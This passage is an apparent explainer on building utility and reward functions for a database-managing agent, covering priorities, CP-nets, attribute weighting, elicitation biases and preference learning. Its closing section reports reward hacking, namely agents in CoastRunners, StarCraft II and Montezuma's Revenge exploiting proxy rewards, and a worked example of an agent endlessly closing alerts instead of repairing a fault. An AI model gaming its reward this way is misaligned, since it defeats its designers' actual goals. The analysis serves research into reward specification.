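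A designer can approximate a strict priority with a huge penalty. If full service has a utility of 100, degraded service 90 and data loss minus one billion, continuity holds again, but the agent still refuses to restart if the risk of data loss exceeds about one in 100 million. The designer can instead limit the risk, for instance by letting the agent choose the best service among all actions with a risk below 0.01 percent. The agent then has no reason to reduce a risk already under the limit, so it would accept 0.009 percent instead of zero to save one second of downtime.

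Most operators who say "safety always first" probably don't mean it strictly. A company that did would switch the database off for good if that were even slightly safer than running it. These operators more likely mean that data loss is far worse than slow service, and the designer still needs to know how much worse.

### Networks of conditional preferences

One way to record and use rankings without asking for numbers is the CP-net, or conditional preference network, which dates from 1999. It stores statements such as "I prefer white wine to red if the soup is fish", which assume that everything else stays equal. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the preference over the second depends on the first (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, *CP-nets*, 2011).

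The database can serve as a small example. The expert makes three statements:

1. Intact data are better than damaged data.
2. If the data are intact, a running service is better than an interrupted one.
3. If the data are damaged, an interrupted service is better than a running one.

The CP-net has an arrow from the state of the data to the state of the service. The second statement makes "intact, running" better than "intact, interrupted". The first statement, applied while the service is interrupted, makes "intact, interrupted" better than "damaged, interrupted". The third statement makes "damaged, interrupted" better than "damaged, running". These three short statements are enough to rank all four outcomes.

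The expert's rules also give the data priority over the service, because both outcomes with intact data rank above both with damaged data. The expert never stated this priority explicitly. Boutilier and colleagues find the same effect in their dinner example, where getting the wrong soup is worse than getting the wrong wine, and call it somewhat surprising. A designer should show the expert the full ranking before using it.

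CP-nets are meant for choices with known outcomes, and their designers explicitly set risk aside. If the agent does not know whether the data are damaged, the order does not determine what it should do. The earlier utilities for these four outcomes gave a threshold of 40 percent, but other utilities fit the same CP-net:

| Utilities, from best to worst | Interrupt the service if the chance of damage exceeds |
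|---|---|
| 100, 99, 30, 0 | 3 percent |
| 100, 80, 30, 0 | 40 percent |
| 100, 80, 10, 0 | 67 percent |

The CP-net also leaves out trade-offs between unconnected variables. Suppose the company prefers not to call an engineer out at night, whatever the state of the database. The CP-net then cannot compare a running service that needs a night call with an interrupted service that does not. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, fill this gap with TCP-nets, which add statements about relative importance that can be conditional. For example, a traveller with a talk to give the next day may care more about the length of a journey than about the airline, but otherwise more about the airline.

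Importance in a TCP-net is strict, which means any loss in the less important variable is preferable to any loss in the more important one. The mild-sounding statement "service matters more than the engineer's sleep" settles a single comparison if service has only two states. If service is measured in minutes of interruption, the statement has the same effect as "safety always first", and the agent will call an engineer out of bed to save one minute.

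Comparing outcomes can also require a lot of computation. Finding the best outcome in a CP-net without loops is easy, because the agent can go through the graph from parents to children and choose the preferred value of each variable. If that outcome is unavailable, the agent may need to compare two others. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that this comparison is PSPACE-complete for general CP-nets, which may contain loops. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no efficient method is known.

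UCP-nets add the missing numbers. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, introduce them because decisions under uncertainty often need the precision of a utility function. Each variable has a table of utilities that depend on its own value and its parents' values, and the total utility is the sum. For the database, the tables could be:

| | Data intact | Data damaged |
|---|---|---|
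| Utility of the state of the data | 80 | 0 |
| Extra utility if the service is running | 20 | 0 |
| Extra utility if the service is interrupted | 0 | 30 |

The sums are 100, 80, 30 and 0, as before. The numbers must also agree with the expert's statements, which requires each parent to outweigh its children. Going from intact to damaged data loses 80 points in the first row and can gain at most 30 in the others. If the designer had valued intact data at 20, "damaged, interrupted" would score 30 and "intact, interrupted" 20, which contradicts the expert's first statement. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman prove that a set of tables agrees with its graph exactly when every variable passes this test, so a designer can use an expert's rankings to find errors in the numbers.

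Some preferences do not fit a UCP-net's parent structure. If two settings should match, the preference over each depends on the other, so neither can be the parent and the designer has to merge them into one variable. Once the UCP-net is complete, the designer can copy it into an influence diagram, with one utility node for each table, as Bielza and colleagues describe.

### Weights from a ranking of attributes

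An expert may be willing to rate the levels of each attribute but not to weight the attributes. The designer can then ask the expert to rank the attributes and use a formula to turn the ranks into weights. Leonelli and Smith define an attribute's weight in an additive utility function as the utility of an outcome in which that attribute is at its best level and all the others are at their worst. The expert should therefore rank the attributes by how much it matters to improve each one from its worst level to its best, not by their general importance. "Data" may matter more than "service" in general, but its weight could still be small if the worst case is losing one minute's changes.

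The best-known formula gives rank-order centroid weights. For n attributes, the weight of the attribute in position i is:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three attributes this gives 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. They are the average of all the weights that fit the ranking, which is also the average of the three extreme cases, (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first weight, for example, is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611. The ranking alone allows the first weight to be anything from 1/3 to 1.

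Barron and Barrett's *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) tests three such formulas in simulations. Each simulation generates a set of "true" weights, keeps only their order, and uses each formula to turn that order back into weights. It then checks whether the new weights select the same option as the true ones. All three formulas did surprisingly well, and centroid weights were the most accurate.

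These results depend on how the true weights are generated. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, centroid weights have an advantage from the start, because they are the average of the sets that fit the ranking. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* also raises the more basic objection that a person's real weights are unknown and may not exist.

*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* uses weights from real decision analyses instead. It compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people had given. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average, followed by equal ratio, which was just as good on three of the four measures, and rank sum. Centroid weights were not among these three. The formulas give noticeably different weights for three attributes:

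| Formula | How it works | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | Average of all weights that fit the ranking | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 |
| Sum reciprocal | In proportion to 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 |
| Rank sum | In proportion to 3, 2, 1 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 |
| Equal ratio | Each weight is 0.716 times the one before | 0.449, 0.321, 0.230 |

Suppose one option is best on the first attribute and worst on the other two, and a second option is the reverse. The first option wins with centroid weights (scoring 0.611), loses with equal-ratio weights (scoring 0.449), and ties with rank-sum weights. In close decisions, the designer's choice of formula can therefore affect the result more than the expert's input does.

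The formulas also limit how much weight an agent can give to one attribute. With three attributes, the first centroid weight is always 5.5 times the last. Suppose the expert ranks data first, service second and the engineer's time third, and rates degraded service halfway between none and full. A failed restart loses both the data and the service. With centroid weights, leaving the database running has a utility of 0.611 + 0.5 × 0.278 + 0.111 = 0.861. A restart has a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0.111 if it fails. The agent therefore accepts up to a 15.6 percent chance of losing all the data to restore full service. No expert gave that figure, and a company that considers data loss a catastrophe would be unlikely to accept it.

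People can make errors when they give numbers rather than just a ranking. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulates such errors and compares equal weights, weights from ranks, and weights from ratio judgments such as "twice as important". The size of the errors determined whether the ratio judgments did better than the ranks. A rough number can still be more useful than a rank, so an expert's uncertainty about the exact weights is not enough reason to discard the estimates.

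### Decisions without numbers

Qualitative decision theory tries to do without numbers for uncertainty as well as for utility. One version uses possibility theory, which gives each state of the world a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely plausible). The order of the degrees matters, but their sizes do not. A possibilistic influence diagram has the same kinds of nodes and arrows as an ordinary one, but its chance nodes contain degrees of possibility, and its utility nodes contain levels on the same ordered scale. Since differences between levels mean nothing, the solver cannot calculate averages, so it compares minimums and maximums. A cautious agent values an action a as follows:

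V(a) = minimum over states s of max(1 − π(s), u(outcome of a in s))

Here π(s) is the possibility of the state and u is the level of the outcome. A bad outcome lowers the value a lot in a plausible state but only a little in an implausible one.

Suppose full service has level 1, degraded service 0.6 and data loss 0. If a successful restart has possibility 1 and data loss has possibility 0.3, restarting has a value of 0.7 and leaving the database running has a value of 0.6, so the agent restarts. If data loss instead has possibility 0.5, the value of restarting falls to 0.5, and the agent leaves the database running. The rankings of outcomes and states don't show how plausibilities compare with outcomes, so somebody has to place both on one scale before applying the formula, for instance by deciding how implausible data loss must be before risking it is better than accepting degraded service.

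A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle how the outcomes compare with the plausibility of states on a common scale, and this comparison can change the choice. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013), a 1999 paper that went online later, gives an example in which two agents agree on the order of four outcomes and on which of two states is more plausible. They differ only in whether they place the less plausible state above or below the outcomes on the common scale, yet the same cautious rule leads them to opposite choices.

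Such rules also ignore some clear advantages. Suppose two faults are equally plausible, and one destroys the data whatever the agent does. With the other, restarting gives full service and waiting gives degraded service. Restarting is never worse and may be better, yet the rules assign both actions a value of 0 because of the first fault. Fargier and Sabbadin (2005), in *Qualitative decision under uncertainty*, note that qualitative models generally violate efficiency, the requirement to prefer an action like restarting here, while expected utility satisfies it.

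### The limits of purely ordinal rules

A designer could also give up the common scale. In *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003) study agents whose preference between two actions depends only on which action has the better outcome in each state. They prove that only one form of decision rule is possible. The agent compares the states in which the first action is better with those in which the second is better, and chooses the action whose group of states is more likely.

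Restarting the database is better than waiting if the restart succeeds and worse if it loses data. Success has a probability of 0.9, so the agent restarts it. The agent would also do so at a probability of 0.51, however severe the data loss, because the rule does not depend on how much better or worse an outcome is.

The rule can also go round in circles. Suppose three faults are equally likely and the agent's actions have these outcomes:

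| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Full service | Degraded service | Data loss |
| Leave running | Degraded service | Data loss | Full service |
| Call an engineer | Data loss | Full service | Degraded service |

Restarting beats leaving the database running in two cases out of three, leaving it running beats calling an engineer in two, and calling an engineer beats restarting in two. Whichever action the agent takes, another action beats it under the rule. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with faults in place of voters. Expected utility avoids the problem here because each action has a one-third chance of each outcome, so all three are equally good.

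If the designer rules out such cycles, the method becomes very limited. Fargier and Perny prove that, with at least three levels of outcome, one group of states must then determine the agent's preferences. If an action is better in every state of this group, the agent prefers it, whatever happens in the other states. If it is better in some of the group's states and worse in others, the agent has no strict preference. When every state is equally plausible, the group contains all of them, so the agent rarely prefers one action to another.

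If the agent must also be able to rank any two actions consistently, the group shrinks to a single state, the most plausible one. The agent considers the next most plausible state only if two actions are equally good in that one. For the database, a successful restart is the most plausible state, so the agent ignores a 10 percent chance of data loss. An agent with the strict priority described earlier would refuse to restart even if the chance of data loss were one in a billion.

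*Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* (Dubois and Fargier, 2003) describes three weaknesses of qualitative criteria: some cannot compare many of the options, some are too adventurous because they consider only the most plausible states, and some have scales too coarse to tell options apart. Fargier and Perny suggest choosing the action most likely to reach a reference level instead. The agent would leave the database running if that level were degraded service, and restart if it were full service. This avoids cycles, but the operator has to choose the reference level, which determines what the agent does.

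### When a ranking is enough

Ordinal methods still have an advantage, because people can usually rank things more easily than they can measure them. *Ordinal judgments in multiattribute decision analysis* (2002) argues that answers such as "more preferable" and "less preferable" are more stable and reliable than numbers. A good utility function also requires time and the help of an analyst, and Brafman and colleagues point out that a customer using an online shop has neither. The customer may not need a utility function if the outcomes are certain. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that displays medical records the way a doctor prefers, with some images shown, hidden or enlarged depending on the others. There is no uncertainty about what each layout will look like, so a CP-net is a sensible choice.

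A ranking can also settle some decisions that seem to need weights. Suppose the expert has ranked three attributes, and two options have these ratings:

| | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The designer only has to check the three extreme sets of weights. Option A scores 0.9 against 0.7 with (1, 0, 0), 0.7 against 0.65 with (1/2, 1/2, 0), and 0.67 against 0.6 with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every other set of weights that fits the ranking is a weighted average of these three, so A scores higher with all of them, and the expert does not need to give any weights.

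When the ranking does not settle a choice, the designer may need only a rough answer. If restarting the database carries a 10 percent risk of data loss, the agent needs to know whether the company would accept that risk, not the company's exact indifference point. If the operator is sure that even 2 percent is too much, the agent should leave the database running. Whether the limit is 0.5 or 1 percent matters only if the agent later faces a risk in that range.

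## How are the numbers obtained from experts?

To complete the database agent's utility function, the designer needs the utility of degraded service on a scale where full service is 1 and data loss is 0. If outcomes have several attributes, the designer also needs a weight for each. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) points out that analysts often take probabilities from experts and utilities from the client. The database expert can estimate how often a restart loses data, but someone has to answer the utility questions on the company's behalf.

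### The standard gamble

The standard gamble compares a certain outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one. The designer might ask: "Would you rather have degraded service all day for certain, or a restart that gives full service with probability 0.9 and loses the data with probability 0.1?" If the answer is degraded service, the designer raises the probability of full service and asks again. If the answer is the restart, the designer lowers it. The questions stop at the indifference point, where the person finds both options equally good. If that happens at 0.98, then:

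U(degraded) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

The agent will then restart the database only if the risk of data loss is below 2 percent. An answer of 0.998 would have lowered the limit to 0.2 percent. So when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, a difference of less than two percentage points in the answer can greatly change the agent's behaviour.

Another version fixes the gamble and adjusts the certain outcome. The designer could describe an even chance of 0 or 1,000 interrupted user-minutes and ask the expert how many interrupted user-minutes would be just as bad if they were certain. If the expert answers 600, then 600 user-minutes has a utility of 0.5 on a scale where 0 user-minutes has a utility of 1 and 1,000 has a utility of 0.

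### Trade-offs and swings

The trade-off method finds weights for an additive function by asking how much of one attribute a person would give up for another. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the usual steps. The designer first sets the worst and best level of each attribute, then asks which one the person would most like to move from worst to best. For the database, let interrupted work range from 1,000 user-minutes to none, and the engineer's time from four hours to none. If the person would rather remove the interruption, the next question is:

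"Option A interrupts 1,000 user-minutes and needs no engineer. Option B needs an engineer for four hours. How many user-minutes could B interrupt and still be just as good as A?"

An answer of 750 means that saving 250 user-minutes is worth four hours of the engineer's time. If the ratings follow a straight line, 750 user-minutes has a rating of 0.25, so the engineer's time has a quarter of the weight of interrupted work. Since the weights add up to 1, interrupted work has a weight of 0.8 and the engineer's time has a weight of 0.2.

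In swing weighting, the person gives the ratios directly. They imagine an outcome with every attribute at its worst level and pick the attribute they would first move to its best level. That improvement scores 100 points, and the person scores the other improvements relative to it. Scores of 100 for data, 60 for service and 40 for the engineer's time give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In both methods, the expert knows the ranges before making a judgment. Without a range, the question "how important is safety?" has no definite answer, because it depends on how much data would be lost in the worst case.

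### Weights that ignore the range

When the range of an attribute changes, its weight has to change too. For example, suppose lost changes range from 0 to 10 minutes and interrupted work from 0 to 1,000 user-minutes, and interrupted work has twice the weight. If both ratings are linear, losing one minute of changes is as bad as interrupting 50 user-minutes. The designer then learns that a failure can lose an hour of changes, and extends that range to 60 minutes without changing the weights. Losing one minute is now only as bad as interrupting about 8 user-minutes, so the agent sacrifices data far more readily. To preserve the original trade-off, lost changes would need three times the weight of interrupted work instead of half.

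People tend to make the same mistake as this designer, and Keeney called it "the most common critical mistake". Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods of eliciting weights. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the attribute's range. Swing and trade-off weights did change, but less than the theory requires.

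Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, who asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and gas plant sites, suggest that people may already have a plausible range in mind and so see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes a little. Letting people use their own ranges may not help, though. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better. It also found a smaller bias when a regression calculated the weights than when people stated ratios directly.

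Stating the range therefore only partly solves the problem. The designer can also convert the finished weights back into a trade-off and ask the expert, "Is losing one minute of changes really only as bad as interrupting 8 user-minutes?"

### Weights that grow when an attribute is split

An attribute can gain weight just because the designer describes it in more detail. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The more detailed objectives received significantly higher total weights. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgments of whole outcomes.

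One explanation, from *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by giving every attribute an equal share and then adjust too little. In a simple version of this idea, the company's true weight for data is 0.4, and people stop halfway between equal shares and their real preferences. With three attributes, the weight for data starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.37. If the designer splits data into "lost records" and "damaged records", two of the four attributes now concern data, so their combined weight starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.45. A designer who knew that people stop halfway could reverse the calculation and recover 0.4.

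The paper develops a correction of this type, using weights from employees of an electric utility. Applying such a correction to one expert is risky, though, because it would introduce a new error if that expert does not have the average bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages over large groups do not describe individual behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute could also lower its weight.

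It is unclear how much these biases matter outside experiments. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, found no reports of them in real applications, but they believe analysts have ignored the problem.

### The pull of certainty

In a standard gamble, one option is always certain, and people seem to give certainty extra value. Wakker and Deneffe tested this with 54 students and medical residents. They asked participants to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and to choose between two operations. One operation gave more years of life if they had the first disease, and the other gave more if they had the second. Participants adjusted the second operation's benefit until both operations seemed equally good.

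Let p be the chance of the second disease. With the first disease, the operations give R and r years, where R is larger. With the second, they give x and Y years, where Y is the number that the participant adjusts. Indifference then means:

p × [u(Y) − u(x)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

The first question set x at 6 years, and the average answer was 11.3. The researchers then asked three more times, each time using the person's previous answer as the new x, and the averages were 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The right-hand side of the equation was the same every time, so each step added the same amount of utility. This is true for any p, even if people misjudge it, as long as they misjudge it the same way each time. On a scale from 0 (6 years) to 1 (31.5 years), 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

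Twenty participants also answered standard gambles about these three outcomes. Their average answers were 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. An agent with these utilities would be very cautious. It would choose 11.3 years for certain over an even chance of 31.5 or 6 years, although 11.3 years is only a quarter of the way up the other scale. The gap was smaller in a similar experiment with money, where the averages were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793.

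The two methods clearly disagree, but this alone does not prove that the standard gamble is at fault. Wakker and Deneffe prefer their method, the gamble trade-off, because, unlike the standard gamble, it gives correct utilities under several leading theories of how people distort probabilities.

The method is also harder to use. Only 41 of the 54 participants gave usable answers. Most of the others misunderstood the questions or did not finish, and for four, no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early error carries forward. The method needs an attribute that the person can adjust, such as interrupted user-minutes, so it cannot directly compare full service, degraded service and data loss.

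### Inconsistent answers from one expert

In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, 336 people weighed an apartment's rent against its distances to work and to the shops. Some questions asked how large a change in the person's most important attribute would balance a full improvement in another attribute. Others asked how large a change in another attribute would balance a full improvement in the least important one. If a person's answers were consistent, both kinds of question would give the same weights.

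| Average weight | Comparing with the most important attribute | Comparing with the least important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

For one participant, the two weights of the middle attribute differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues explain the differences by anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. The person adjusts an attribute upwards from its worst level and stops too early. In the first column, this makes the middle attribute seem less valuable, because a small improvement in the most important attribute appears to match it. In the second column, it makes the middle attribute seem more valuable.

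The remedy they test is the best-worst trade-off, which uses both types of question and finds the weights that fit all the answers as closely as possible. It gave the middle attribute a weight of about 0.30. But a compromise between two sets of answers will fall between them, so this result doesn't show that the new weights are closer to what people want.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found that starting points matter in other methods too. Swing weighting starts with 100 points for the most important attribute, while a method called SMART starts with 10 points for the least important. Compared with SMART, swing weighting gave more weight to minor attributes and less to major ones. Rezaei and colleagues also stress that the true weights are unknown in almost all real decisions, so disagreement between methods is easier to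 measure than error.

Bielza and colleagues recommend asking the expert in several ways and then working towards a consensus. This exposes contradictions, which the designer can show to the expert. The presentation *System debiasing* lists similar remedies, including consistency checks, training and averaging answers, but notes that very little work has tested them in practice.

### Choosing the next question

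Every question takes time, and some answers would not change what the agent does. Chajewska, Koller and Parr therefore choose questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision.

For example, the designer may think that the utility of degraded service is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.96. If a restart has a 10 percent risk of data loss, its expected utility is 0.90. Leaving the database running has an average utility of 0.88, so without asking the expert, the agent should restart. A standard gamble question could reveal the true value. If it is 0.80, the agent still restarts and gets 0.90, but if it is 0.96, the agent leaves the database running and gets 0.96. Asking raises the average utility from 0.90 to 0.93, so the designer should ask if taking the expert's time reduces utility by less than 0.03.

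If the risk of data loss were only 2 percent, restarting would have an expected utility of 0.98 and would be better in both cases. The question would then have no value for this decision because the answer couldn't change it, though it could still matter for later ones. The calculation also depends on the designer's first guess about the expert's utilities. If that guess wrongly rules out 0.96, a useful question will look worthless.

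### Each answer as a cut

Shi and Knox choose questions that narrow down the weights as fast as possible, regardless of what decision comes next. Their reward function is a weighted sum, so each answer to "which of these two trajectories is better?" divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out the side that implies the opposite answer.

With two weights, each between 0 and 1, the possible pairs of values form a square. Let w₁ be the value of saving 100 user-minutes and w₂ the value of saving one hour of the engineer's time. The designer asks which of the two the expert would rather save. If the expert chooses the user-minutes, w₁ must be at least as large as w₂. The line w₁ = w₂ cuts the square along its diagonal, and the designer discards the half where w₂ is larger.

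The designer next asks the expert to compare 100 user-minutes with two engineer-hours. If the expert prefers to save the two hours, then 2w₂ is at least w₁, which removes half of the remaining triangle. After two answers, the designer knows that 100 user-minutes are worth between one and two engineer-hours, and only this ratio affects the agent's choices.

With more weights, the method finds a central point in the remaining region and constructs two trajectories whose comparison cuts the region through that point. The number of questions is of order n log κ, where n is the number of weights, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. For five weights, a region of size 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45. The actual number of questions is this figure multiplied by a constant that the formula doesn't specify. Greater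 precision requires few extra questions, since halving the tolerance adds only 5 to the figure.

Shi and Knox choose their questions so that the expert's answers can never conflict. Each new question divides the region of weights that fit the earlier answers, so some weights remain whichever answer the expert gives. The expert never gets "the same (preference) question twice".

This guarantee applies to the list of constraints, but a real expert can still contradict himself. Suppose 100 user-minutes are worth 1.5 engineer-hours to the company, but the expert mistakenly chooses the single engineer-hour on the first question. The designer then discards the half of the square that contains the correct weights. The expert answers every later question correctly, always choosing the user-minutes over anything less than an hour. The remaining region shrinks towards the first cut, giving an estimate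 of about one hour for 100 user-minutes. The designer gets no warning, because none of the later questions could expose the mistake.

Such slips are likely over a long interview. An expert who answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time has only a 10 percent chance of getting 45 in a row right. The designer could repeat some early questions in a different form, even though the method treats them as redundant. The designer could also repeat any question whose cut lies right next to the final weights.

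### Allowing for mistakes

Instead of treating an answer as a fixed constraint, the designer can treat it as evidence. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

G is a trajectory's return. The probability that the expert prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is 0.5 if their returns are equal, 0.73 if A's return is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. The designer then looks for the weights that make the expert's actual answers most probable. A single mistaken answer makes the correct weights somewhat less probable but does not rule them out, so later answers can outweigh it.

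Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use this model but note the objection that it assumes the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in return. A person may find it easy to compare two trajectories that differ in one attribute and hard to compare two that differ in six, even if the difference in return is the same.

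Biases are a more serious problem than random errors. If an expert always overvalues certainty, the errors all point in the same direction, and the model represents them as a real preference. More answers of the same kind would only make the designer more confident in the wrong weights.

### Features and preferences from language models

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a two-stage method for learning a reward function without running the agent. This is useful if trial runs would be slow or dangerous.

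In the first stage, two copies of a language model discuss the task, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list objectives, keep those that can be measured from the agent's observations, and write each one as a short program, called a feature. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The model also guesses the possible range of each feature's total over a whole trajectory.

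The second stage finds the weights. EARS picks random values within these ranges to create imagined trajectories, such as one with few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or one with more cases under looser rules. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. From many candidate pairs, EARS selects the one whose answer is most uncertain given the answers so far. The expert says which trajectory is better, and EARS updates the weights.

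Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and self-driving cars on a highway. Each domain had two known reward functions for EARS to recover. The alignment score measures how similarly the learned and known functions rank 500 trajectories, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

No human labelled any of the preferences. In one set of tests, the known reward function generated the labels, either without errors or with Bradley-Terry noise. With 2,000 noisy labels, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin task. These scores may be too favourable because, to label imagined trajectories, the researchers translated the known reward function into EARS's features and fitted this translation on the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring.

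In the other tests, the language model Gemini 3 labelled the pairs after reading a description of the goals. Another language model had written this description from the known reward function. The baseline, direct prompting, gave a model the same description and asked it to write the reward function in one go. With a highly detailed description, the scores were:

| What the known reward function covers | Direct prompting | EARS |
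|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness, changes of rules, and tightening rules when few people are infected | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness and changes of rules | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risk and dose | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and low blood sugar | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

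EARS did better than direct prompting in five of the six cases, and by a wide margin in two. Both methods used the same description, so the improvement came from how the researchers used it. Answering many narrow comparisons apparently worked better than choosing all the weights at once. However, neither method came close to the traffic function that combines speed with safety. With a less detailed description, like one a careful person might write, EARS did worse than direct prompting on that function.

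A detailed description of the goals often did little to improve direct prompting. For the first insulin function, the score was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with a highly detailed one. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, so the differences mean little. For the first pandemic function, the score was −0.08 with no description and −0.14 with the detailed one. But the detailed description raised the score for the second insulin function from −0.20 to 0.84. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model given a thorough description has produced a suitable reward function.

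It is still uncertain whether EARS would work with a human expert. The simulated tests used 1,000 error-free labels or 2,000 noisy ones, which would take an expert about 8 or 17 hours at 30 seconds per label. The expert would also have to judge many imagined trajectories that could never happen in reality, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can do that meaningfully.

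## Why can a utility function built from sound rules lead to bad decisions?

Even if each of the database expert's rules is good advice, an agent that maximises a utility function built from them can still do harm. People apply a rule in situations they know and drop it when it stops making sense, but the agent keeps maximising, even if that leads to an option no expert has considered. Researchers call the function that represents the intended preferences the true utility or true reward, and a function that stands in for it a proxy.

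### Rewarding a means as an end

Suppose the expert says that good engineers close alerts quickly and repair the fault behind them. The designer gives the agent 1 point for each alert it closes and 10 points for repairing the fault, which ends the task. Until then, a new alert appears whenever the agent closes one. The designer also discounts later rewards, multiplying their value by 0.95 for each step of delay.

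Repairing the fault immediately is worth 10 points. Closing alerts forever is worth twice as much:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

Closing n alerts and then repairing the fault is worth 20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ. This grows with n but never reaches 20, so the agent always does better by putting off the repair, and it never repairs the database. The designer could raise the reward for a repair above 20, but that threshold depends on the discount. With a discount of 0.99, closing alerts forever is worth 100, so the reward would have to be above 100.

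*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects real cases of this kind. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there without finishing the race and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In StarCraft II, agents received points for damaging enemy units. Instead of destroying units with regenerating shields, they let the shields recover and damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues point out that such a loop depends on the environment as well as the reward. If the targets in the lagoon had not reappeared, circling would have earned nothing.

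Even a small reward for a means can be enough to cause this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish the reward of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards that are likely to follow. A reward function conflates the two if, apart from rescaling, it equals:

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

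Here β is the degree of conflation, a number above 0 and up to 1.

The main example has three situations. The first has a reward of 0, and the agent has only a small probability ε of leaving it at each step. The second has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on. The third has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the first. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the second situation a reward of 5 because it leads to the third. Under this function, always moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step and staying in the second situation earns 5, so the agent stays. Its true average is then −1 per step, the lowest possible.

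Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this result in the example if M is large enough and ε small enough. They attribute this to an environment where the agent cannot reach the best situation often and can easily remain in a poor one on the way there. The alerts example is similar, because the agent can repair the fault only once but can close an alert at every step.

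This error can occur even if nobody deliberately rewards a means. An expert who compares two short trajectories may prefer the one that ends closer to a repair, expecting the repair to follow. The usual Bradley-Terry method assumes the expert judges only what happens within each trajectory. If experts also consider what they expect to happen next, and they compare single steps, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use on the way to a key. However, the theorem about small errors covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires.

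### Paying for progress without changing the goal

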